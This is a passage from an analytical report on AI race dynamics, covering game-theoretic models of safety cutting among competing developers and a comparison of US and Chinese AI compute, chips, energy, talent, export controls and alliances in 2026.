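Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses safety *s*, the second team has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the second team then gets 1 − *e*, so this option is worth (1 − *e*)*s*.
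- It can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. This option is worth almost *s* − *D*, its own chance of success.

The second team stays behind if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to:

*s* ≤ *D*/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, capped at 1. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' rule. The leader has to worry only about the second team, because teams further back have more ground to make up.

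In this rule, the number of teams affects safety only through the size of the lead. Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The *n* teams then divide that range into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length, so the leader's average lead over the second team is 1/(*n* + 1). This is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. If *e* is 0.5, a leader with the average lead chooses a safety level of 0.67 when there are two teams and 0.33 when there are five.

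If *e* is 0.1, a leader with the average lead chooses full safety in both cases, which might suggest that numbers stop mattering when enmity is low. However, some leads are much smaller than average, and a leader that is barely ahead still cuts corners. The paper's formula for the overall probability of disaster takes every possible lead into account, and gives these results:

| Number of teams | Risk of disaster if *e* = 0.1 | Risk if *e* = 0.5 | Risk if *e* = 1 |
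|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 14% | 53% | 75% |
| 5 | 22% | 67% | 83% |

Risk rises with the number of teams at every level of enmity in the table, but enmity has a larger effect than the number of teams. Five teams with little enmity are much safer than two teams that each regard the other's success as a disaster. The percentages are only illustrations, since nobody knows how to measure real capabilities on this scale.

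### What the competitors know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. The second case is plausible because an AI developer may have little idea how hard the remaining problems are, even though it knows its budget and staff.

The next table applies their formulas with *e* at 0.5 and varies how much the teams' capabilities differ. When capabilities range from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, skill matters more and a team gains relatively little by cutting corners.

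| What each team knows | Two teams, range 0 to 1 | Five teams, range 0 to 1 | Two teams, range 0 to 5 | Five teams, range 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, because a team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' can make the race either safer or more dangerous, so the paper's conclusion that information increases the danger does not always hold.

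When capabilities range from 0 to 5, secrecy is safer than openness. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if that capability is low, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If everyone's capability is public, even a very strong team cuts corners when a rival is close behind.

This also explains the paper's main exception to the rule that more teams mean more risk. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, five teams are safer than two, because the best of five is more likely to be strong enough to feel secure. Armstrong and colleagues still doubt that splitting up teams would often help, partly because the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other.

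Their teams choose a safety level only once, so none can slow down on condition that the others do too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead lets two firms adjust their speed continuously. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for those firms to keep to a slower pace. Secrecy may therefore reduce the pressure to cut corners in a single contest, but make it harder for rivals to slow down together.

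### When luck affects who wins

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck in a race between two states. If one state's score is higher by *d*, its probability of winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

Here *m* is the race's "decisiveness", or how reliably a higher score leads to victory. A state with a score advantage of 0.1 wins 62% of the time if *m* is 5 and 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's choice approaches the *D*/*e* rule.

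More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether openness helps. States that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety sharply. In the paper's main example, where enmity is 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

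Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness tends to rise as a technology gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent far more on the project. If AI follows the same pattern, the temptation to cut corners will be strongest when AGI looks close. A government that believes exaggerated claims about how quickly and predictably AI is advancing might feel that temptation too early.

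Their example of the danger of secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence that a false belief about a rival can speed up a build-up. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the two sides were mostly competing over numbers of missiles, and the example does not show how carefully either side developed them.

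Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser also runs dangerous tests, each state's precautions protect it less, because it is still exposed to the other's mistakes. Both then take fewer precautions. They find this with two states, but the same reasoning suggests that extra developers could be dangerous even if they had no chance of winning.

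### Laggards that take risks

Stafford and colleagues dispute the *D*/*e* rule's conclusion that a close race is always more dangerous than one with a clear leader. In their model, which they describe as preliminary, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy its most powerful version, deploy a weaker one it understands better, or wait until it knows more.

A state that has fallen behind may deploy too early because it expects to lose if it waits. This happens when enmity is high and the state's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning. If such a state caught up, the race would become less dangerous because the state could get the same performance more safely. If enmity is moderate or the state has little chance of winning, it waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up.

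An experiment offers some support for the idea that competitors who fall behind become more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race, the opponent's behaviour and early momentum. These findings came from exploratory analysis rather than preregistered tests. The risk in the experiment also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

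Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of disaster from each deployment is below about 17%. Above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one is ahead, and both use the better-understood version if they draw level. Research that cut the risk of each deployment from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the overall risk of disaster, because states that had been holding back would start deploying their most powerful version.

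With three states, the main results still hold, but the states' relative positions in the race also matter. If enmity is low or the laggards are weak, one leader and two laggards is the safest arrangement. If enmity is high and the laggards are capable, a three-way tie is safest. Between these cases, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either arrangement. Stafford and colleagues do not prove that a third state raises the risk, but they suspect it would if rivals could no longer keep secrets from each other.

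### Recent models that vary the number of developers

Two models from 2026 directly address what happens as the number of developers grows. Both are about companies, but their reasoning could apply to states.

In Gan's model, identical AI laboratories choose how much of their compute to use for making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain, and a laboratory that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize. Adding a laboratory makes the others race harder, because each then bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has one more rival from which it could take the prize.

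The results below cover the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Racing laboratories | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% (the maximum allowed) | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the 75% figure for three laboratories from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it. The figures in the table are therefore not forecasts, and the model's contribution is the difference between the rows.

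That difference depends partly on assuming that the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same however many laboratories there are. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the pressure to race peaks at three laboratories, and each may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five, because a catastrophe could start in more places.

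More competitors increase the danger in two models of a technology race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) keeps the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among more firms. Firms then shift resources from safety to speed, which raises the risk. Between states, this resembles a group of allies splitting a joint AI programme into national ones. Gan instead gives each new laboratory its own compute, which resembles India building a large AI programme of its own.

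Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competing firms may delay rather than hurry, so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments. A race to the bottom is more likely when moving first brings a large advantage and when the firms' technologies are similar. A middle power that could copy a leader's system cheaply might likewise prefer to wait and see what went wrong with it.

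Sharing discoveries could also weaken the effect of the number of competitors. If every laboratory in Gan's model published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace that is best for the group. In practice, laboratories publish more slowly and less completely. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings too, and this is a serious omission when the competitors are states.

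### How well the models fit states

A state can contain several competing teams. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* lists the role of non-state developers among the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, and several American companies compete with one another as well as with China. A world with two great powers could therefore have many more than two racing teams. By the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, with *e* at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 42% if each of two states has one project and 72% if each has three laboratories that all race separately.

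This calculation probably overstates the difference, because it assumes that an American laboratory minds losing to another American laboratory as much as losing to a Chinese one. The laboratory's executives might, for commercial reasons, but the US government would not. A government could also reduce the number of teams by merging its laboratories, but if its rival saw the merger as a bid for dominance, enmity might rise enough to cancel out the safety benefit.

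Another objection is that safety work may not slow development. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that clear rules can help companies develop AI faster by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research behind this argument concerns environmental regulation, a rather distant comparison. Still, some safety work plainly makes AI more useful, since customers want systems that follow instructions. A team would do that work however many rivals it had. The models apply to precautions that cause delays, such as holding back a finished system for months of testing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites safety researchers who resigned from leading laboratories in 2024 because they were concerned that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. Their resignations suggest that some precautions do slow companies down.

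Leads may also be too brief to matter much. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that giving up safety for a temporary advantage makes no sense. Under the *D*/*e* rule, a briefer advantage makes losing matter less, which lowers *e* and makes the leader safer, but a narrower gap lowers *D* and makes the leader less safe. If *D* and *e* both fall by half, the leader's choice stays the same. The danger is greatest when the gap is narrow and governments still believe the winner will gain a lasting advantage.

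Governments may also misjudge the gap. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.3 but thinks its lead is only 0.05. It chooses safety of 0.1 when it could have chosen 0.6. If it instead believes it leads by 0.3 when its real lead is 0.05, it chooses safety of 0.6, and a rival that knows the true gap can win with safety just below 0.55. The overconfident government loses the race, but the winner's safety level is much higher than the 0.1 that accurate information would have produced. In this model, the more dangerous mistake for everyone is to overestimate a rival, as the US Air Force did in the 1950s.

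## How AI power is distributed in 2026

Estimates of America's AI lead over China in 2026 range from about 3 percent to more than twenty to one, depending on the measure.

The number of poles counted also depends on the measure used. Waltz's superpowers could survive without their allies, and a country that passes Tugendhat's test for AI could likewise keep competing after a rival tried to cut it off. No statistic measures that ability directly, so analysts count what contributes to it or results from it, such as computing capacity, money, models, chips, electricity and researchers.

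### Compute and money

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent. GPU clusters are large groups of specialised chips that work together to train and run AI. Germany, Japan and France had very small shares, although they have long had some of the biggest scientific supercomputers.

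In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. This estimate and the earlier one use different methods, so they do not show that China's share fell from 15 to 10 percent.

China's share is hard to estimate. The US Federal Reserve (2026) warns that data on Chinese clusters cover only verified systems and so give a lower bound. The amount of smuggled compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, but the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The American lead is very large whether it is roughly 16 to 1, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American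 chips* estimates, or about 7 to 1, as the customs data imply.

The gap in private investment is larger still. Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI (The Next Web, 2026). These figures overstate the American lead because they leave out state money, and China's latest national chip fund alone has $47.5 billion. Spending on data centres may be a fairer measure. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from the consultancy Rhodium Group, finds that American companies outspent Chinese ones by five to one in 2022 and 2023 and by ten to one in 2025.

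### The effective number of powers

Political scientists often need to say how many parties a parliament "really" has when some are tiny. They divide one by the sum of the squared shares, and the same formula works for states:

*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

*N* is 1 when one state holds everything and 2 when two states hold half each. If five other states split the remaining tenth equally in the cluster data of May 2025, the sum of the squared shares is 0.75² + 0.15² + 5 × 0.02², or 0.587, and *N* is 1/0.587, or about 1.7. Splitting the remainder among ten states instead barely changes the result, because squaring makes small shares count for very little.

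The formula also fits counts of notable models, which Epoch AI selects for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. For 2024, Segal gives 40 for the United States, 15 for China and 3 for Europe. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 American models, 30 Chinese, 5 South Korean, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

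| Measure | Shares or counts | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| GPU cluster performance, May 2025 | US 75%, China 15%, five others 2% each | 1.7 |
| AI compute added since 2022 | US 72%, China 10%, five others 3.6% each | 1.9 |
| Notable models, 2024 | US 40, China 15, Europe 3 | 1.8 |
| Notable models, 2025 | US 50, China 30, South Korea 5, four others 1 each | 2.3 |
| Private investment, 2025 (US and China only) | US 96%, China 4% | 1.1 |

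The formula measures how concentrated compute is, so a score of 1.9 doesn't necessarily mean there are almost two powers. A world in which one state had 72 percent of compute and 28 others had 1 percent each would also score 1.9, with no second power at all. We therefore also have to look at who holds the second-largest share and how far ahead of the third it is. The customs data give a higher score than the cluster data, even though China's share is smaller in them, because they show more compute in third countries.

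The rise from 1.8 to 2.3 for models deserves some caution too. The list counts a leading general-purpose model the same as a much less capable one that researchers cite heavily. It also changes as Epoch AI adds entries. Using a version from a month earlier, Goujon and colleagues report 45 American and 31 Chinese models for the same year.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many tests. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. Open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, have been closer. Epoch AI finds that the best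 of them have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

Lags this short suggest near parity. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) says China has nearly erased the American lead, with the top American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March 2026. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. But a month later Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a gap of 28 percent, with the top American model scoring 65 and the top Chinese one 47 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

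Percentages like these depend on how the test is scaled, so a lag in months is easier to interpret. But when progress speeds up, the gap in ability widens even if the lag stays the same. A state seven months behind has about two-thirds of the leader's level if an ability doubles every year, but less than a third if it doubles every four months.

### Why the measures disagree

A sevenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of only about seven months, partly because each improvement in AI takes several times more compute than the one before. If each improvement took ten times as much compute as the last, a state with a seventh of the leader's compute would be less than one improvement behind.

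Following also takes fewer resources than leading. Chinese laboratories can train on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation, and copy techniques that American laboratories have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. If this is right, following roughly halves China's lag but would not be enough to put it ahead.

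National shares of compute also don't show who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many systems are available remotely through cloud services, so a computer's location does not determine who benefits from it. Chinese companies, for example, have rented American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Epoch AI also thinks that most compute probably goes to organisations other than the frontier laboratories, so the American total overstates how much the United States uses to build the best models.

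Compute still matters after a model is finished. If two states had equally good models and one had seven times the compute, it could run about seven times as many copies. The extra copies might matter more than a few months' lead in quality for writing software or searching a rival's networks for weaknesses. The lag is a better guide to how soon a rival will be able to do something at all, while compute is a better guide to how much of it the rival can do.

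### The supply chain and energy

Neither leader makes its AI chips alone. Nvidia designs its chips in California. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. No other company makes the type of machine that prints the finest patterns. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung control roughly 85 percent of that market, and the American company Micron has the rest.

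These suppliers gained influence in 2026, when chip production, according to CNAS (2026), began to limit how fast anyone could add compute. New factories take years to build, so money alone cannot end the shortage quickly.

China's position is weaker because US partners control most of these steps and export controls limit what they can sell to China. According to Goujon and colleagues, TSMC's capacity for the most advanced chips is more than 11 times that of the Chinese producers Huawei and SMIC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The 2028 figure reflects two projected advantages for Nvidia, 11 times as much usable memory and about 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte.

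Other countries, in turn, depend on China for raw materials. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, and its rare earths go into the magnets inside chipmaking tools and robots. It produces about 79 percent of the world's germanium, which the fibre-optic cables in data centres need. In October 2025 Beijing announced that foreign companies would need a licence to trade magnets, or products containing them, if certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the content. It postponed the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with Washington. Goujon and colleagues doubt that China could enforce such a rule everywhere, but think that threatening to enforce it against chosen targets might be enough to influence other governments. Opening a new rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years.

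The United States and China can therefore hurt each other, though probably not equally. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. That estimate covers only chips, not the minerals China would most likely use to retaliate.

Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea can each block a step in making advanced chips, but this does not make them leading AI powers. A Dutch government that stopped ASML's exports could slow AI development everywhere, but it could not build a leading system itself. It would also face pressure from Washington, because ASML's machines contain American technology.

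Energy is China's clearest advantage. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 it will have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than double the American figure. Much of this would come from coal plants that now run less than half the time. Chinese hardware uses about 2.5 times as much power for the same computing, so the supply is equivalent to about 110 gigawatts of American data centres, still enough to match the United States. However, China lacks the chips to use it.

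### Talent, research ties and military use

China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, but many of them have gone to work in the United States, which still has more AI talent than any other country. However, Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. Where researchers work may depend on compute as well as visas. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors that the talent gap comes from the compute gap, since laboratories with few chips can run fewer experiments and give researchers fewer chances to learn.

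Published research looks much more evenly divided. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) uses nearly two million AI papers to measure which countries collaborate with and cite each other more than chance would predict. The United States and China have drifted apart since the 2000s and form two poles. The United States has significant collaborations with 46 countries and China with 17. Britain and Germany have moved towards the United States and away from China, while France, Japan and Canada have moved closer to both. South Korea and Taiwan have moved towards China and away from the United States, even though both are essential to the American chip supply. Scientific ties are evidently a poor guide to strategic alignment. The dataset also ends in 2021, before most of the current rivalry over AI.

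Military use of AI should matter most to a theory about war, but it is the hardest to compare between countries because armed forces keep much of it secret. Segal reports that the American military used Anthropic's Claude model to support operations in Iran, and that China has a comprehensive plan for moving AI from companies to its army. These examples show that both countries take military AI seriously, but not which is ahead.

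### Whether companies are powers

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The US government owns very little by comparison. Stanford HAI finds that the government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, less than a tenth of what private investors spent on AI in 2025.

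AI looks far less concentrated when counted by company instead of by country. If the five companies had equal shares and each other owner had very little, the effective number of companies would be about 10. The real figure is lower because the five companies' shares differ, but it is probably still well above 2.

Segal argues that the leading companies are themselves geopolitical actors. They understand their systems better than regulators do, and in a dispute over tax or content rules they could cut off a weaker state's access to models or compute. Governments that depend on foreign models have reason to worry about this. In 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5, a public version of its powerful Mythos model, for all users within days of launch.

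But that episode also shows the limits of corporate power. Someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, and according to Goujon and colleagues, export controls then forced a shutdown on the company. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. In China, as Segal notes, the Communist Party is clearly in command.

Companies can bargain with governments. The Pentagon, for example, was still relying on Claude when it punished Claude's developer. But companies have no territory or armed forces, and their own governments can restrict their sales or take over their data centres. It therefore makes more sense to treat them as capabilities that a state controls imperfectly than as poles. Imperfect control matters more for the United States, because a president who orders a faster or slower AI programme needs companies to carry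 out the order.

### Bipolar, unipolar or layered

The case for calling the AI world bipolar relies mainly on which countries make the leading models. No third country comes close to the American or Chinese total, and China is only months behind the United States. Segal sees the AI world as bipolar, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls AI competition "fundamentally a two-country race". Goujon and colleagues add that China is the only country with a credible path to producing nearly everything AI needs domestically, which is close to what Waltz meant by a great power.

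For questions about war and deterrence, AI power in 2026 is better described as bipolar than unipolar, although the two poles are far from equal. Compute, chip production and private investment support a unipolar reading, as does the fact that every frontier model since 2023 has been American. On this reading, China looks like a pole because it can borrow from the United States, and it would fall further behind if the borrowing stopped. The usual reply is that poles don't have to be equal. The Soviet Union was a superpower even though its economy was probably never much more than half the size of the American one. China's disadvantage in compute is much larger than that, but the United States has to take seriously a state that can reproduce its most dangerous capabilities within a year.

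A third view is that the distribution of power differs from one layer of the technology to the next. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, told a congressional committee that China is running several AI races at once, over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world. He attributes this partly to China's shortage of compute and capital. Goujon and colleagues score each layer from 0 to 4, mostly by market share. The partners in their table include Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European Union.

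| Layer | United States | Partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The United States leads clearly in only two of the eight layers, and in semiconductors its partners hold nearly all the strength. These results partly reflect how Goujon and colleagues built the index. Their semiconductor score averages equipment, materials and fabrication but omits chip design, where American companies dominate. China scores higher on models because the index counts adoption as well as performance, and China's cheap open-weight models have many users.

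Qian makes a more fundamental objection in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, arguing that many of China's supposed advantages have little to do with frontier AI. She thinks Americans who are anxious about losing a race mistake resources, such as China's spare electricity, for useful capabilities. Goujon and colleagues could answer that they are looking ahead to the 2030s, when robots and connected devices may matter more than the best model. Who is right depends largely on how fast AI improves. If it reaches superintelligence within a few years, a lead in magnets or device assembly will probably come too late to help China. If progress levels off, models will become easier to copy, and the advantage will shift towards whoever can build and sell the machines that use them.

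## Two-power rivalry: how the United States and China race and balance

The United States and China are unequal AI powers, but a rivalry between unequal powers can still be stable. In a stable AI duopoly, neither government would believe that it had to attack the other, or rush out AI it could not control, to avoid losing. Theories of great-power war and models of technology races suggest four conditions for this:

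- The two sides are roughly equal, or the gap between them stays about the same.
- Each side can estimate what the other's AI can do.
- The balance shifts slowly enough for governments to notice and adjust.
- Each government controls its companies and allies well enough to keep them from causing a crisis or undermining its policy.

### How far the rivalry meets these conditions

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the lag has been fairly steady. But, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* summarises, people who believe in a feedback loop in AI research expect any gap to widen once the loop begins.

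Each side can estimate the other's capabilities only roughly. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps explains that progress lies in datasets, private code and private computing clusters, which outsiders cannot easily observe. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is a little more hopeful in the same volume, because he thinks governments can already make informed estimates of each other's compute. But those estimates don't show who is really using a data centre, what they are using it for or how good their algorithms are. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks.

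The balance could also shift much faster than it did in the Cold War. American and Soviet officials had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build military contacts. Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. No shift that fast has occurred between the United States and China, but a government that expects one may not wait to see whether it happens.

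The United States has less control over its companies than China has over its own. Nvidia spent years fighting for the right to do more business in China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* reports that authorities also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company and large Nvidia customer, of passing Nvidia's technology on to China. Chinese companies, however, depend on chips that other governments can withhold.

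### American chip controls and Chinese responses

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or the tools to make them, without a licence. It said it wanted to keep them from the Chinese military. Nvidia then designed versions of its chips for China with slower connections between them to stay within the rules. The department restricted those chips too in October 2023, and high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

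China's government retaliated with its own controls, requiring licences from August 2023 to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. It also put more money into domestic chips. That August, Huawei began selling a phone whose processor SMIC had made with a more advanced process than the American rules were meant to allow. Huawei's Ascend chips have since become the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.

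Chinese companies also learned to get more out of limited hardware. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Its engineers wrote specialised code to make up for the slowed-down connections between these chips. DeepSeek put the cost at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

Some critics concluded that the controls had backfired by forcing China to innovate. The shortage probably did give Chinese companies more reason to innovate, but every AI company wants cheaper training, and Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. Some Chinese progress may also have come from evading the controls. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest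 that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy.

American policy became less consistent in 2025. In April the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It reversed course in July, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to a deal on rare earth magnets. In December the administration agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25 percent charge. The H200 is still two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin chips.

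In May 2025 the administration had also scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes the gap this left, which let Chinese companies rent time abroad on advanced chips they could not buy.

On 16 November 2026 Washington moved to close it. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and data centres with American AI chips must check their customers more carefully. The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and promised countermeasures without naming any, dpa-AFX reports. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China".

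A day later Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping even the chips it was still allowed to sell to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. A private company had thus restricted China's supply more than the US government required, months after lobbying for looser limits.

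China's moves in this sequence were mostly responses to American ones. The American moves had more varied causes, including Chinese military plans, Nvidia's redesigned chips, smuggling and the trade talks. They also depended on who was winning arguments in Washington. dpa-AFX notes that the Commerce Department added an unusual remark to the November rule, saying the Treasury and the National Security Council had drafted the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had recently accused the Commerce Department of holding up tighter controls, while President Trump said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not wanted to damage relations with China. A Chinese analyst who read each change as part of a single plan would probably have misjudged American intentions.

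### Spending, deregulation and military adoption

American spending on data centres is harder to explain as a reaction to China. In Richardson's equations, a state that builds mainly in response to its rival slows down as the rival falls behind. American companies have widened their spending lead over Chinese ones since 2023, yet their spending has accelerated. This suggests that they were mostly responding to one another and to expected profits.

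Deregulation has a clearer link to China, at least in officials' statements. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues include the Trump administration among critics of AI regulation who warn of losing ground to competitors. But Trump's revocation of President Biden's main executive order on AI could not have been a response to R1, the DeepSeek model that alarmed American investors in January 2025. Trump had promised the revocation during his campaign, and he carried it out on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before investors reacted.

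China has not deregulated in response. It still requires companies to register public chatbots with the authorities and to label AI-generated content. This shows that a government can compete hard in AI without removing its regulations. But many of these rules serve censorship more than safety, so they aren't evidence that Chinese developers are more careful.

Military planners have been the most open about reacting to each other. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon and that Chinese forces still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She said it would help overcome China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to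 $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

These statements are better evidence of motives than of results. Replicator, for example, reportedly delivered hundreds of systems by its deadline rather than thousands. Still, the statements meet the test for an arms race better than the spending figures do, because each side names the other's forces as a reason to build. Rendall and colleagues worry that such competition will speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis.

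### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Both countries have also looked for partners. The American grouping, Pax Silica, aims to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure and to reduce dependence on China. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, counts seven countries that signed the Pax Silica declaration at its launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that formed the alliance. By August 2026, ITIF counted 25 signatories.

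China's grouping is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing proposed in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) adds Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Serbia and Belarus, and reports ten African and twelve Asian members.

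| Document | Date | Signatories | Content |
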